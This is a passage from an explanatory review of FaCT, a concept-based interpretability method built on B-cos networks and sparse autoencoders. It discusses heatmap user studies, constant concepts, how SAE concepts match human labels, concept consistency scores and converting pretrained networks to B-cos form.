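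The heatmaps appeared to help most with early concepts, raising ratings by about half a point on average. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give four examples of large increases: 1.0 to 3.2, 2.0 to 3.8, 2.0 to 5.0 and 1.8 to 4.3. These overstate the usual benefit because the researchers picked the concepts that improved most. Their graph of the effect also includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Only about four people rated each version, so some of those low ratings were probably due to chance and would have risen with a different group even without heatmaps.

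### Constants that come back as concepts

The network still needs constants after its biases are removed. In early layers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts that were active in every picture, and deleting them made the accuracy collapse. They suspect that these concepts represent average activations. The contribution of such a concept is exact, but a user learns little from it about a particular picture. When the researchers left these concepts in place, FaCT's contributions still ranked the remaining ones better than the other measures did.

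Böhle and colleagues had found a similar problem in B-cos networks. Some networks treated the edges of every picture as evidence for all the classes, and the object as evidence against the wrong ones. The heatmaps showed this accurately but were hard to interpret. The researchers fixed this by changing the training targets so that the logits for wrong classes would be near zero instead of strongly negative. The new heatmaps highlighted the objects.

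### Do the concepts match what people mean?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE concepts with human labels. Matching several SAE concepts to one label worked better than matching them one to one, and SAEs with moderately sized dictionaries were the most interpretable. If FaCT also represents wheels with several concepts, the exact contribution of any one concept understates how much wheels matter to the decision.

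The split also depends on the SAE. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues changed how many concepts the SAE kept per position in DenseNet-121, the similarity between the resulting dictionaries was 0.76 after the second block and 0.70 after the last. Two FaCT versions of the same network can therefore give different explanations, even though each explanation is exact for its own version.

Two later projects use the C²-score to compare other concept methods. *CFM* (2026) reports higher scores than two earlier models that also show where their concepts occur. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts from the 8,192 in an SAE. The selected set was a hundredth to a thousandth the size of the full dictionary, and its concepts were more consistent on all six datasets. They were also at least as consistent on most of the datasets when compared with only the concepts that an ordinary linear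 classifier used. A similar selection might shorten FaCT's explanations, but these tests measured consistency, so they don't show whether FaCT would keep its accuracy.

### Replacing a standard classifier

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, especially for foundation models. *B-cosification* (2024) instead converts pretrained networks and trains them further. Some converted networks reached the same accuracy and interpretability as B-cos networks trained from scratch, and did so up to nine times faster, but the larger ViT_C models showed no speedup. A converted CLIP model remained competitive at classifying images without task-specific training. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts language models in a similar way, and *COMIX* (2025) uses B-cos layers in a classifier that explains its decisions with prototypes.

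Conversion reduces the training a B-cos network needs, but it also changes the classifier. The standard and B-cos versions of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate but may rely on different features, so someone who has to explain the decisions of a standard ResNet-50 already in use can't rely on FaCT's exact sums. The sums do apply when FaCT itself makes the decisions, which is an option for anyone free to choose the classifier.
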